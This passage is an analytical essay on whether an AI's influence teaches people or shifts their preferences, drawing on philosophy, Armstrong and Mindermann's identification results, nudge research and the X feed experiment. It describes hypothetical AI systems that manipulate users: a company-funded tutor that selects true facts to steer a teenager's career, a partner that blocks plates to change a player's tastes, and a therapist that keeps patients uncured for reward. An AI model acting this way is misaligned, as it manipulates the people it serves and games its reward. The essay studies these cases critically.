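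Survey evidence on music leaves open how common the skill explanation is. The survey chapter on the arts reports Italian data in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listened mainly to popular music. The musicians might have learned to enjoy more kinds of music, or discovered that they already liked them. People with broad tastes may also be more likely to take up an instrument.

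A person can start choosing differently without any change in what she wants for its own sake. She may also come to love something more because she understands it better. In that case, the same lessons made her more competent and changed how she wants to spend her time.

### When learning and valuing go together

Some people set out to acquire a value. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, in a 2018 book of that name. Her examples include a student who takes a music appreciation class because she hopes to come to love classical music. The student can't yet fully explain why the music is worth the effort, because the class is supposed to help her see that. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that they rest on a dim, early grasp of a value she expects to understand better later. An ambitious student, by contrast, might take the same class to impress people, a goal she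 already understands.

Callard regards coming to appreciate music as a kind of learning. The student can misunderstand the music, notice the mistake and improve. For the student, hearing what is good in a quartet and coming to care about it are parts of a single achievement. If she could describe the quartet's merits perfectly but still found it boring, she would not have learned what she came to learn. An observer who recorded a gain in competence and a separate change in final preference would be counting one change as two.

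This account works well for a student who comes to love music, which most people agree is worth loving. But a cult recruit may go through much the same steps, beginning with a vague sense that something valuable awaits him, studying hard and ending up devoted. Calling only the student's change learning requires a view about what is worth valuing, and people disagree about that far more than about practical facts such as how long a soup takes to cook.

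In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers experiences that people cannot properly imagine in advance. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people what it is like and nothing else could have taught them that. It is personally transformative if it changes what they most care about. Having a child can be both. Someone deciding whether to become a parent cannot work out its value to her, because she does not know what it would be like for her. She also does not know whether to judge by her current preferences or by those she would have as a parent.

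A new parent's learning and change in preference happen together and have the same cause, but that doesn't make them the same thing. She might find out exactly what it is like to have a child and not care about it as she expected to. Lang (2025) makes a similar point about aspiration in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, where someone may get to know a value better halfway through pursuing it and find that it has lost its appeal. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he was living it. An AI assistant that got him writing would teach him a great deal about being a poet, but he would want it less.

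Lang discusses AI advisers that would help a person become who she wants to be. He warns that her picture of that future self may be incomplete, unrealistic or contradictory, and that it usually changes. The adviser must therefore either keep to the values she began with or follow them as they change. If it follows them, it may end up serving wishes that its own advice helped produce.

### A tutor who selects what to teach

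An engineering company might pay for an AI tutor for a sixteen-year-old who is undecided between engineering and medicine. The tutor could teach her only things that are true and useful, but choose them to make her want to become an engineer.

A tutor might change which career a pupil prefers using only true facts. Suppose engineering and medicine each have five attractive features and five unattractive ones, all equally important to her. The tutor teaches her the five attractive features of engineering and the five unattractive ones of medicine. She now thinks engineering is much the better choice, though she would have rated the two equally if she had seen the full lists. Her comparison of the careers has become less accurate even though she has learned five true things about each. A test of competence that included the comparison would detect the problem, and so would a pupil who knew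 how the tutor chose its facts.

A more careful tutor could teach all twenty features and correct any mistake she made about either career. It could still choose bridges for its physics problems, take her to see one under construction and have her design a small one. She does well and enjoys it. After a year, she cares about making things that people will use for a century, which she had never considered before. In Dietrich and List's terms, a new property has entered her motivational state. She now wants to be an engineer, and all her beliefs about the two careers are accurate and her physics is excellent.

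More information might not have prevented this. Lang uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, which is hard because the options are on a par, not because the chooser lacks information. If engineering and medicine are on a par for the pupil, more facts won't settle which she should choose. She still has to decide, and the tutor has arranged which considerations are on her mind when she does.

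Every tutor selects, because no course covers everything, and even a physics teacher with no plan sends some pupils into engineering. Selection alone therefore does not distinguish this tutor from others. It differs in the rule it follows, which is to drop a useful lesson that happens to make medicine more attractive, where an ordinary tutor would keep it. Stigler and Becker note that a plain, accurate fact, such as an offer of a genuine dollar bill for ten cents, can be highly persuasive. They conclude that any difference between informative and persuasive advertising lies in purpose or effect, not in content. Likewise, a transcript of the careful tutor's lessons might contain nothing that a good school would remove.

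The tutor taught the pupil, because her competence rose by standards that do not depend on the tutor's goals. It also shifted her preferences, because without its selection she might well have chosen medicine. An influence can therefore both teach and shift preferences, and it can do a lot or a little of each. A partner that shows a player how to fetch plates early makes her much more competent and leaves her final preferences alone. The partner that blocked the plates changed a final preference and taught the player little that she had wanted to learn.

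Teaching skills and shifting preferences are not fully independent. Information that bears on a choice nearly always changes some instrumental preference, so forbidding all changes in what people want would forbid most teaching. The connection is looser for final preferences. The pupil could have learned the same physics and still chosen medicine, but Callard's student had to come to love the music to learn what she hoped to learn.

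Some models combine the two dimensions. Carroll and colleagues represent a person by one "cognitive state" that covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. This suits cases such as parenthood, where it is hard to tell which of these changed first. But someone who knew only how that state had changed could not tell whether she had become better informed or had come to want something else. Carroll and colleagues also find that the same mathematics can describe both harmful and welcome influence.

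Whether the tutor did anything wrong depends partly on how one judges the process that changed the pupil. To find out how the process changed her, someone would have to measure her knowledge and her plans separately, and compare both with those of similar pupils whose tutor had no interest in their careers. Her behaviour in lessons would not show which had changed, because a pupil who works hard at bridge problems may want to be an engineer or may only want a good mark in physics.

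## Telling new skills from new goals by observing behaviour

An observer usually has to infer a person's beliefs and wants from their actions alone, and several combinations of beliefs and wants may fit the same actions. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

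This is an identification problem, in which more than one explanation fits the data equally well and more data of the same kind may not show which one is right. The same problem arises when explaining why someone's behaviour changed. If Alice switches from ice cream to vegetables after a month with the assistant, the assistant may have taught her about nutrition or changed what she enjoys.

### One change with two explanations

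A constructed example shows the problem in numbers. A person is at distance x from a target and moves toward it by giving a device a single command, u. She believes that the command will move her by b × u. Large commands are tiring, so she chooses the u that minimizes:

(x − bu)² + ru²

The first term is the square of the distance she expects to have left. The second is the cost of effort, and r is how much she dislikes effort. So b is a belief and r is a preference. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives her best command:

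u = x × b / (r + b²)

At first she believes b is 0.5, and her r is 0.25. Her response per unit of distance is 0.5 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 1.0, so at a distance of 10 she gives a command of 10. After a week with an AI partner, she gives a command of 8 at the same distance.

Perhaps the device's true b is 1 and the partner taught her this, so her response is 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.8. Or perhaps she still believes that b is 0.5, but the partner has raised her dislike of effort, r, to 0.375. Her response is then 0.5 / (0.375 + 0.25), which is also 0.8. The two explanations predict the same command at every distance, so watching her use this device more would not separate them. Mixtures fit as well. She might believe that b is 0.75 and have an r of 0.375, which would mean the partner has partly corrected her belief and also changed her preference.

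Her results are no better a guide. If b is really 1, her original command of 10 took her exactly to the target, although she expected to stop halfway. After the lesson, she stops 2 short of it. An observer who measured skill by closeness to the target would conclude that the lesson made her worse. She has improved by her own standard, because her total cost has fallen from 25 to 20, but the observer would need to know r to see that.

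A second device can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that under either one, she knows this device has a b of 0.5. If the partner taught her about the first device, her r is still 0.25, and she responds at 1.0. If the partner shifted her preference, she responds at 0.8. Her belief about the second device is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from r.

This works only if the example describes her correctly. A taught person might wrongly conclude that all such devices are stronger than they look, respond at 0.8 on the second one too, and appear to have changed her preference. Or her beliefs and preferences might be unchanged, but she might have formed a habit of giving only 80% of the command that would suit her best. She would then give a command of 8 on both devices, as would someone who had come to dislike effort more. A third device, known to have a b of 1, would separate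 these two people, because the one who dislikes effort more would give a command of about 7.3 and the one with the habit would give 6.4. However, some other habit would fit the commands on all three devices.

### Why more observation does not settle it

There is always another such explanation, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner turns what she wants into what she does, and includes her reasoning, biases and false beliefs. Her policy, π, is the result:

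π = p(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows a person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. Every reward function is still compatible with that policy, because there is a planner that produces it whatever reward function it receives. Someone who loads onions all day may love onions and plan well, or hate them and have a planner that loads onions regardless.

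The second device helped only because the example assumed that the person minimizes her cost exactly, which fixes everything about her planner except b. Tian and colleagues' model relies in the same way on the assumption that people usually choose actions that suit their beliefs. Real people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and an observer who misses a bias may mistake its effects for a preference.

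A wrong guess can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an AI system does for someone, there is a reward function that fits her behaviour and under which the system's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann also apply their framework to advertising. Suppose a system shows someone a manipulative advertisement, sees her buy the product and concludes that she likes it. Her behaviour is equally consistent with her now wanting the product and with her being manipulated into acting against wants that haven't changed. They say that a system overrides someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour scores badly by that function. An observer can apply this definition only after deciding what she wants. They acknowledge that the definition is also too broad, because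 it counts a system as overriding her reward function if it merely fails to make her perfectly rational.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. We might expect this preference to rule out a planner that ignores what a person wants, because such a planner seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

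If a planner and reward function fit a person, a program can produce her policy by applying one to the other, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few more lines of code can turn the policy into an absurd pair that also fits. In one such pair, the person wants nothing and her planner is a copy of the policy. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she was going to do, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. These pairs are about as simple as any that fit, so a preference for simplicity won't exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to some measures of simplicity that also count a program's running time.

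Choosing the simplest account of someone's behaviour can't even show whether she likes or hates what she pursues. Suppose we reverse the sign of the reward function in a sensible account and make the planner seek the lowest score instead of the highest. The new account describes a person who wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always fails to get it. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, and the second takes only slightly more code to write.

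Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, but their argument for this is weaker. They point out that the sensible account would have to give the exact size of every bias, such as how much irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, which seems to be more for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple method of deriving wants from behaviour.

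All this shows only that the sensible account is complex, not that something simpler would produce the behaviour. If people's actions do come from beliefs and wants, describing those beliefs and wants might be the shortest description. The same reasoning would cast doubt on physics, where a "law" that just lists every event fits the data perfectly. This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't help an observer much, because the sensible account would still be about as simple as its reversed version. A physicist who only wants predictions can ignore a pair of minus signs that cancel out, but an assistant that gets the sign of Alice's wants wrong will work against her.

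People can infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Since the theorem applies to them too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and no one can derive them from observation alone.

### Three tests and what they assume

Observers can still test for a change in belief or preference if they are willing to make such assumptions. One test is to supply information that the person may lack. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he holds it. She stays in. She may want the money and trust the odds that he doesn't have that hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he does.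 If she could see that his cards were weak, she would stay in for the money but fold to please him. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading her choice this way already assumes a great deal about her, including that she wants the same thing when the cards are showing as when they are hidden.

The same approach works for the person with the device, along with a question about her beliefs and the second device, which is a transfer task:

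| Test at a distance of 10 | If the partner taught her | If the partner shifted her preference | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give her a second device that she knows has a b of 0.5 | Command of 10 | Command of 8 | She dislikes effort equally on both devices and does not apply the lesson to the second |
| Ask how far a command of 8 will move her on the first device | 8 | 4 | Her answer matches the belief she acts on |
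| Tell her that the first device has a b of 1 | Command stays at 8 | Command falls to about 7.3 | She believes it, and hearing it changes nothing else |

Asking people about their beliefs is the easiest of these tests, but people may act on beliefs they cannot put into words. Tian and colleagues' participants gave better commands without reporting that they understood the robot arm better. Asking someone to point to where the arm will stop is therefore more reliable than asking whether she understands it. A pupil may also learn to recite the right answer while still acting on the old belief.

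Supplying information can also mislead the observer by changing r. A person who hears that she has been working harder than necessary might start to resent the effort. The transfer task avoids this, but it needs a new situation in which the observer knows what the person believes. For example, the observer could pair the player who loads onions because she thinks her partner serves faster with a partner she knows to be slow.

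The tests are more convincing together. If she gives a command of 10 on the second device, predicts the first one correctly and doesn't react to the true value of b, a rival explanation has to account for all three results. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that one exists, but an observer may reasonably reject that explanation as too contrived. The observer would then know what had changed, but still not whether the influence was acceptable.

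### Separating beliefs from wants through comparisons

Instead of watching what people do, an observer can ask them to compare short sequences of events. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that a person scores each sequence as follows:

score = (rewards along the way) + V(final state)

V is the future reward a person expects from where the sequence ends, so it depends on her beliefs. Suppose she wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly thinks a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, near the treasure. She may then prefer a path that ends at the left edge. An observer who assumes she knows the map will infer that she wants the robot at that edge. If the observer instead estimates V separately and allows it to be mistaken, the estimate of V will contain her error, and the reward function will still reflect her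 goal.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this method recovers what she wants under two assumptions. First, a reward function can express her preferences between whole futures. Second, she judges every sequence by imagining how it would continue under the same model of the world, in which the starting point makes no difference in the long run.

They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. Only one of them believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and reappear on the opposite side, so they often made different choices. The method still recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, more than any real person would make, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated people also chose by exactly the rule that the method assumed. That rule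 fixes the planner, so the result is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

The method learned faster when both sequences ended in the same state. V is then the same for both and cancels out, so only the rewards along the way can affect the choice. In the cooking game, an observer could show a player two recordings in which the team delivers the same number of soups and leaves the kitchen in the same state, but the player loads onions in one and serves in the other. A player who has come to like loading onions should choose the first, while one who loads them only to get more soups delivered has no reason to prefer either.

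### When a system mistakes means for ends

Common methods of learning a reward function from human choices leave V out by assuming that people count only the rewards within each sequence. Marklund and colleagues analysed what these methods learn if people also think ahead, in the case where a person compares single steps from the same starting point and the system has unlimited data. The learned reward function is then V plus a constant, so the system treats whatever leads to something good as good in itself.

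Such a system would confuse teaching with preference shift. Suppose Alice learns that vegetables are healthier than she thought, but her tastes stay the same. She now expects a better future from eating them, so V rises, and the system's estimate of her reward for vegetables rises with it.

The mistake can also lead the system to act badly. Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states: the common state (reward 0), the instrumental goal (reward −1) and the terminal goal (a large reward, M). Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability, ε. The system can stay at the instrumental goal or move on to the terminal goal, which sends it back to the common state.

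With illustrative values of M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a system that always moves on earns an average of about 0.97 per step. If the system has learned a reward of 5 for the instrumental goal instead of −1, then under that learned reward staying there earns 5 per step and moving on earns only about 1.03, so it stays. The person gets −1 per step, the worst average possible in this example. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixing of means and ends has this effect when M is large enough and ε small enough.

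Their results are theoretical, but they cite a similar failure in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. A human therapist might first ask a patient to resist washing for one minute, then gradually increase the time. If the AI has learned to value the one-minute successes for themselves, it might keep asking for one minute, because it can get no more reward once the patient is cured and leaves.

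### Answers that change without any influence

Comparing people's answers before and after an influence can also mislead, because people sometimes change their answers without being influenced. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when people choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

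On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6–20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly split. Nobody was trying to influence them between sessions, and the descriptions of the patients stayed the same. Finding this much change after two weeks with an AI partner would therefore be little evidence that the partner had caused it.

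Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues sorted participants by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and by how much the decision rules fitted to their answers changed between sessions. When they trained a separate model on each person's answers, the error rate was 0.16 higher on average for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. A single language model trained on everyone's answers together made more errors overall, but the gap between the two groups was smaller, at 0.05.

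Keswani and colleagues found that many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These participants may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. The researchers think an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but they could not tell from the choices alone which had occurred. They recommend also asking people for their reasons.

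For the person with the device, the tests would have to detect a difference between commands of 10 and 8, or between 8 and 7.3. If her commands vary by that much from day to day, an observer would learn very little from a single trial of each test. The observer would need to repeat the tests and compare her with people who had used the device for just as long without the partner.

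## Reversibility as a test

Reversibility is an appealing test of whether a change in a person was acceptable, because people usually worry less about an influence they can get out of. But "reversible" has at least three meanings, and a change is often reversible in one sense but not in another.

A change may fade without any effort from the person when the influence stops. For example, a player whose partner always sets out the plate may serve quickly, then slow down again with a new partner. The person may also be able to undo the change deliberately, by switching a phone setting back or, with more work, by training herself out of a habit. Or she may keep the change but decline to act on it, as a trained pianist can choose not to play.

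### Nudges and boosts

Researchers in public policy have developed a test based on fading. In 2008, Thaler and Sunstein popularized the "nudge", which steers behaviour by rearranging the setting in which people choose, without forbidding any option or changing the financial stakes much. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's *Nudging and Boosting* (2017) contrasted nudges with "boosts", which build people's competence to make their own choices. It listed reversibility as one of seven differences between the two, and a later version, *Nudging and Boosting Financial Decisions* (2019), explains it more fully.

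Their example of a nudge is Save More Tomorrow, a scheme that puts part of an employee's future pay rises into a pension unless the employee opts out. It works because people tend to leave arrangements as they are, and because giving up money next year feels easier than giving it up now. The scheme uses these tendencies without changing them.

One boost taught people to turn probabilities into counts. Suppose 1% of people have an illness, and a test detects 80% of cases but wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Many people find it hard to say how likely someone who tests positive is to be ill, but counting makes it easier. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 8 of them test positive, while 99 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. So 8 of the 107 positive results, or about 7%, come from people who are ill. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught this method with a computer tutorial and found no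 drop in performance after 15 weeks.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's rule is to remove the intervention, keep everything else the same, and see what people do. If they return to their earlier behaviour, the intervention was probably a nudge. If the new behaviour persists, it was more likely a boost. The rule assumes that people retain competences once they have them, and that the behaviour fits their values, since someone who has learned to compare pension funds may still not want to.

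The same article also uses "reversible" to mean that people can undo a nudge themselves. Thaler and Sunstein require that people can easily avoid a nudge, for instance by opting out of the pension. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff note that some defaults may fail this requirement because they rely on people's inertia. A default's effect can therefore stop when the policy does, yet be hard for people to reverse while the policy is in place.

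The fading rule also has exceptions. Doctors reason better about a test when someone gives them the figures as counts, but they may do no better with the next set of percentages. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff call this a short-term boost, and limit their rule to long-term boosts and to nudges that do not inform people. They also accept that a nudge can create a habit if it affects someone often enough, and say that it "turns into a boost" when the habit outlasts the nudge.

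This concession creates a problem in the kitchen example. The onion player still loads onions when nobody blocks the plates, so the rule counts his partner's influence as a boost. But he continues because he now likes the work. The rule treats lasting behaviour as a sign of competence, when a lasting preference would produce it too.

### When a lasting change is worse

A simple measure shows how much of a change remains:

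persistence = (after − before) / (during − before)

Suppose a player serves 10 soups an hour, then 14 while her partner lays out the plates, then 10 again with another partner. Her persistence is 0 / 4 = 0. A second player also goes from 10 to 14 because her partner showed her a faster route. She stays at 14 afterwards, so her persistence is 4 / 4 = 1. The onion player chose onions in 20% of rounds before he met his partner, loaded them in 80% while the partner blocked the plates, and now chooses them in 68%. His persistence is 48 / 60 = 0.8.

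Most people would be glad that the second player's figure is high and sorry that the onion player's is. If his new preference had faded overnight, the partner would only have given him some dull rounds. Because it lasted, it affects how he plays with every later partner. It also makes him less likely to try to reverse the change, since he now judges the plates by it. For the player who learned the route, it would have been disappointing if the skill had faded. Help has taught her something only if its effect lasts after the help ends, so tests of learning take the help away.

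These two views are compatible if persistence only prolongs an influence's effects, making a lasting benefit better than a brief one and a lasting harm worse. In that case, we need to know whether an influence was good before we can count its persistence for or against it, and we can't learn that from the reversibility test.

Fading is also less reassuring when the influence is continual. An effect that would wear off in a day can shape someone's choices for years if she uses the system every morning. A company could truthfully report that its users' preferences return to normal after a week without the system, even if hardly any users stop for that long.

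Field experiments show that influences that look alike can differ in how long their effects last. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers used quizzes with incentives to get young American adults to follow particular video creators. Participants kept watching those creators in the month after the quizzes ended. By contrast, the paper cites an experiment by Broockman and Kalla in which most Fox News viewers who received an incentive to watch CNN soon returned to their old habits. We can't infer from this difference which group had found something worth watching.

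### Keeping a change without acting on it

Perhaps the test should be whether the person can decline to act on a change, however long it lasts. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe the competence gained from a long-term boost as something people can use at will. A player who knows the quick route to the plates can still take the slow one. Her skill gives her another option, and she chooses according to the preferences she already had.

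A new preference changes the criteria a partner uses to choose. The onion player no longer wants to fetch a plate, but he would if someone asked him to, and he could act on another reason to serve, such as a sore hand. Someone with an addiction, however, may have excellent reasons to stop and still fail. Checking whether a person can decline therefore separates a lasting skill from a lasting compulsion, while checking whether the change fades does not.

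Five familiar cases show how the three meanings differ:

| Case | Does it fade when the influence stops? | Can the person undo it deliberately? | Can the person decline to act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | Very little | No | Mostly, though she will read a short word as soon as she sees it |
| Default setting, such as automatic pension enrolment | Yes for new employees; those already enrolled tend to stay | Yes, by opting out | Yes, by opting out |
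| Acquired taste, such as a liking for olives | Slowly or not at all | Not simply by deciding to | Yes |
| Addiction | In part, but cravings can outlast the use | Sometimes, with great effort and often with help | Often not |
| Skill lost through disuse, such as school French | Yes | Only by neglecting it | Yes |

A test based on whether an effect fades would group school French with the pension default, even though the French lessons were teaching. The pupil became competent in French and then lost the skill for lack of practice. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff assume that competences stay stable. This holds over 15 weeks for people who learned to count cases, but it would fail for many skills over ten years, so the test's result can depend on when the observer checks.

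Literacy and addiction can both outlast whatever produced them, so persistence does not distinguish a learned skill from a changed preference. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff use "boost" to mean brief, optional training, usually for adults, in things like assessing risks or managing money, and they do not count ordinary reading lessons. Yet someone who applied their persistence rule to a newly literate person's behaviour would probably conclude that she had received a boost.

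A ban on every influence that people cannot undo would have the strange result of forbidding anyone to teach children to read, because nobody can decide to stop being able to read. Reversibility works better as a test of a default that enrols an employee in a scheme, but only if she knows that she is enrolled and gets round to leaving.

Of the three tests, the ability to decline gives the most sensible results, because addiction is the only one of these cases that clearly fails it. But a liking for olives passes whether the person tried them out of curiosity or ate them because her AI partner kept ordering nothing else. The onion player passes too. If his case is objectionable, it must be because of how he came to like onions or what he lost because of it, and his ability to decline isn't evidence about either.

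### Whether boosts are morally better

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff argue that boosts respect autonomy more than many nudges do. A boost needs the person's active cooperation, so she has to know what it is for and can refuse it, while a nudge may work without her noticing. This argument depends on openness and consent, not persistence. They allow for exceptions. A compulsory course would limit pupils' autonomy even if it boosted their skills, and parents who learn how to make maths part of bedtime may use that competence to steer their children.

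Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, responds to an article in which Hertwig and three co-authors called for a move from nudging to boosting. He sees attractions in building people's capacities, but does not think a policy is morally superior just because it counts as a boost. He argues that its moral standing depends on its details and the setting where people use it.

One of his examples is an infographic on breast cancer screening, which follows 200 women with screening and 200 without it:

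| Outcome per 200 women | With screening | Without screening |
|---|---|---|
| Die of breast cancer | 3 | 4 |
| Survive after treatment | 12 | 8 |
| Have a cancer they never learn of, and avoid treatment | 0 | 3 |

For every woman whose life screening saves, three others go through treatment they did not need. The infographic presents the facts much as a booster would want. But women who understand these facts may decide against screening, and Bovens points out that more women might then die. He wonders whether this is why the National Health Service declined to publish the infographic, though its leaflet does give both figures in words. He concludes that when full understanding conflicts with public health, it may be right to boost a little less.

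Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) respond in *A reply to Luc Bovens* that the infographic is incomplete because it leaves out healthy women who get a false alarm. They also argue that women differ in what they value and should not have to leave the decision to officials or to a medical industry with its own interests. Including false alarms would worsen the conflict Bovens describes, since they are another drawback of screening and could discourage more women from attending. The claim about who should decide is a better answer, but it is a moral argument for informed choice that does not depend on the idea of boosts.

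Bovens also argues that one act can be both a boost and a nudge. Hertwig and his co-authors recommend a phone app that interrupts mindless scrolling, and count it as a boost because people use it to steer themselves. They also suggest longer family meals to get children to eat more fruit and vegetables. Bovens replies that longer meals boost the parent's ability to provide healthy food, but only nudge the children. If people may boost themselves by arranging nudges, he sees no reason why voters could not do the same through an elected government.

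The reply from Hertwig, Michie and colleagues does not address the family meal example. They say that boosting is one policy tool among many and is no argument against seatbelt laws or tobacco taxes. They accept that labels risk oversimplifying, but think that names such as "boost" help policymakers find possible solutions and see the values behind them. A label can be useful for this without settling whether any particular policy is acceptable, so this defence does not answer Bovens's main objection.

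The app is also hard to classify under the fading rule, because the answer depends on whether the observer looks at behaviour or competence. If its owner deletes it, she may well start scrolling again, which would make the app a nudge. But she would still know how to block her scrolling, which would make it a boost.

### The experiment on X's feed

A large experiment on the social network X is the most prominent recent evidence that an algorithm's influence may outlast its use. In 2023, X offered its users two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered and hid some of those posts and added others from accounts they did not follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) used this choice to study switching to the algorithm and switching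 away from it, without cooperation from X.

They recruited active users in the United States through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed each person already used. About 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. They then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it. At the end, 4,965 people completed the survey, and about 85% of them reported keeping to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

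This design contains two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the algorithm with those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

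| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (p = 0.014) | −0.06 (p = 0.081) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (p = 0.016) | +0.04 (p = 0.150) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (p = 0.026) | 0.00 (p = 0.992) |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (p = 0.007) | +0.01 (p = 0.773) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 (p = 0.004) | +0.02 (p = 0.453) |
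| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 (p = 0.824) | 0.00 (p = 0.883) |

Switching the algorithm on made attitudes more conservative. An effect of 0.12 is small, enough to move someone from the middle of a typical range of opinion to about the 55th percentile. In the raw answers, 25.2% of people who switched to the algorithm found the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not. The shift seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

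Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on attitudes. The p-value for the combined measure implies a 95% range of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, which rules out an equal and opposite effect of −0.12. Philine Widmer, who worked on the experiment, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that the team had not expected the effects to be so one-directional.

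Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Political activists accounted for 27.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organizations accounted for 11.3% and 26.7%, respectively. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, but those who switched away from it did not follow noticeably different accounts from those who stayed.

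Following an account also brings its posts into the chronological feed. After the seven weeks, among people who had started without the algorithm, those who had switched to it had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not. Turning the algorithm off therefore leaves part of its influence in place, just as an employee already in a pension scheme stays in it after the firm stops enrolling people automatically. Changing the feed setting back would undo the change a user could see, but she would have to go through her list of accounts to undo the rest.

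The experiment does not directly show that anyone's changed attitudes lasted. No participant switched to the algorithm for seven weeks and then back, so the persistence formula has no "after" figure. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by comparing two groups. Nature Asia (2026) goes further, stating in its summary that the effects last after people leave the algorithmic feed. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo is more cautious, calling persistence a hypothesis in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

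The inference could fail if the algorithm had never changed the people who started on it. Users of the chronological feed had opted out of the default. They were also slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. The researchers found the same results after reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics, but could not rule out differences in traits such as a desire for control. People who had used the algorithmic feed for years might also need longer than seven weeks to change back.

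Even if the attitudes lasted, it would be hard to tell whether the feed had taught people something. Someone who comes to rank immigration above health care may have learned new facts, believed false ones, or begun to care about different things. The researchers measured opinions but not whether people had become better informed. By the fading rule, a lasting change would suggest a boost, yet few people would call it one without knowing whether users' beliefs had become more accurate.

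The researchers could test persistence directly by moving people to the algorithmic feed and later moving them back, with a comparison group that never left the chronological feed. They could also restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half of those who returned. If attitudes reverted only in that half, the newly followed accounts had sustained the change. If attitudes stayed changed in both halves, the people themselves had probably changed.

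## Later endorsement as a test

Another way to judge a change in a person is to ask her afterward whether she approves of it. Pupils often thank a teacher for something they resisted at the time. A boy who hated his piano lessons at nine may be grateful for them at thirty, and few people would trust his childhood opinion over his adult one.

The test is appealing partly because the person judges the change herself, so nobody else has to decide what is worth wanting. She may also know more later. When Callard's student signed up for the class, she could not explain why classical music was worth the effort, and Paul's new parents could not have imagined parenthood in advance. If only their earlier opinions counted, they would have to judge these changes when they understood them least.

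However, the onion player approves too, and now regards the blocked plates as a favour. The blocking made him like onions and also made him glad that he likes them. We would expect him to approve whether or not the influence was good for him, so his approval is very weak evidence that it was.

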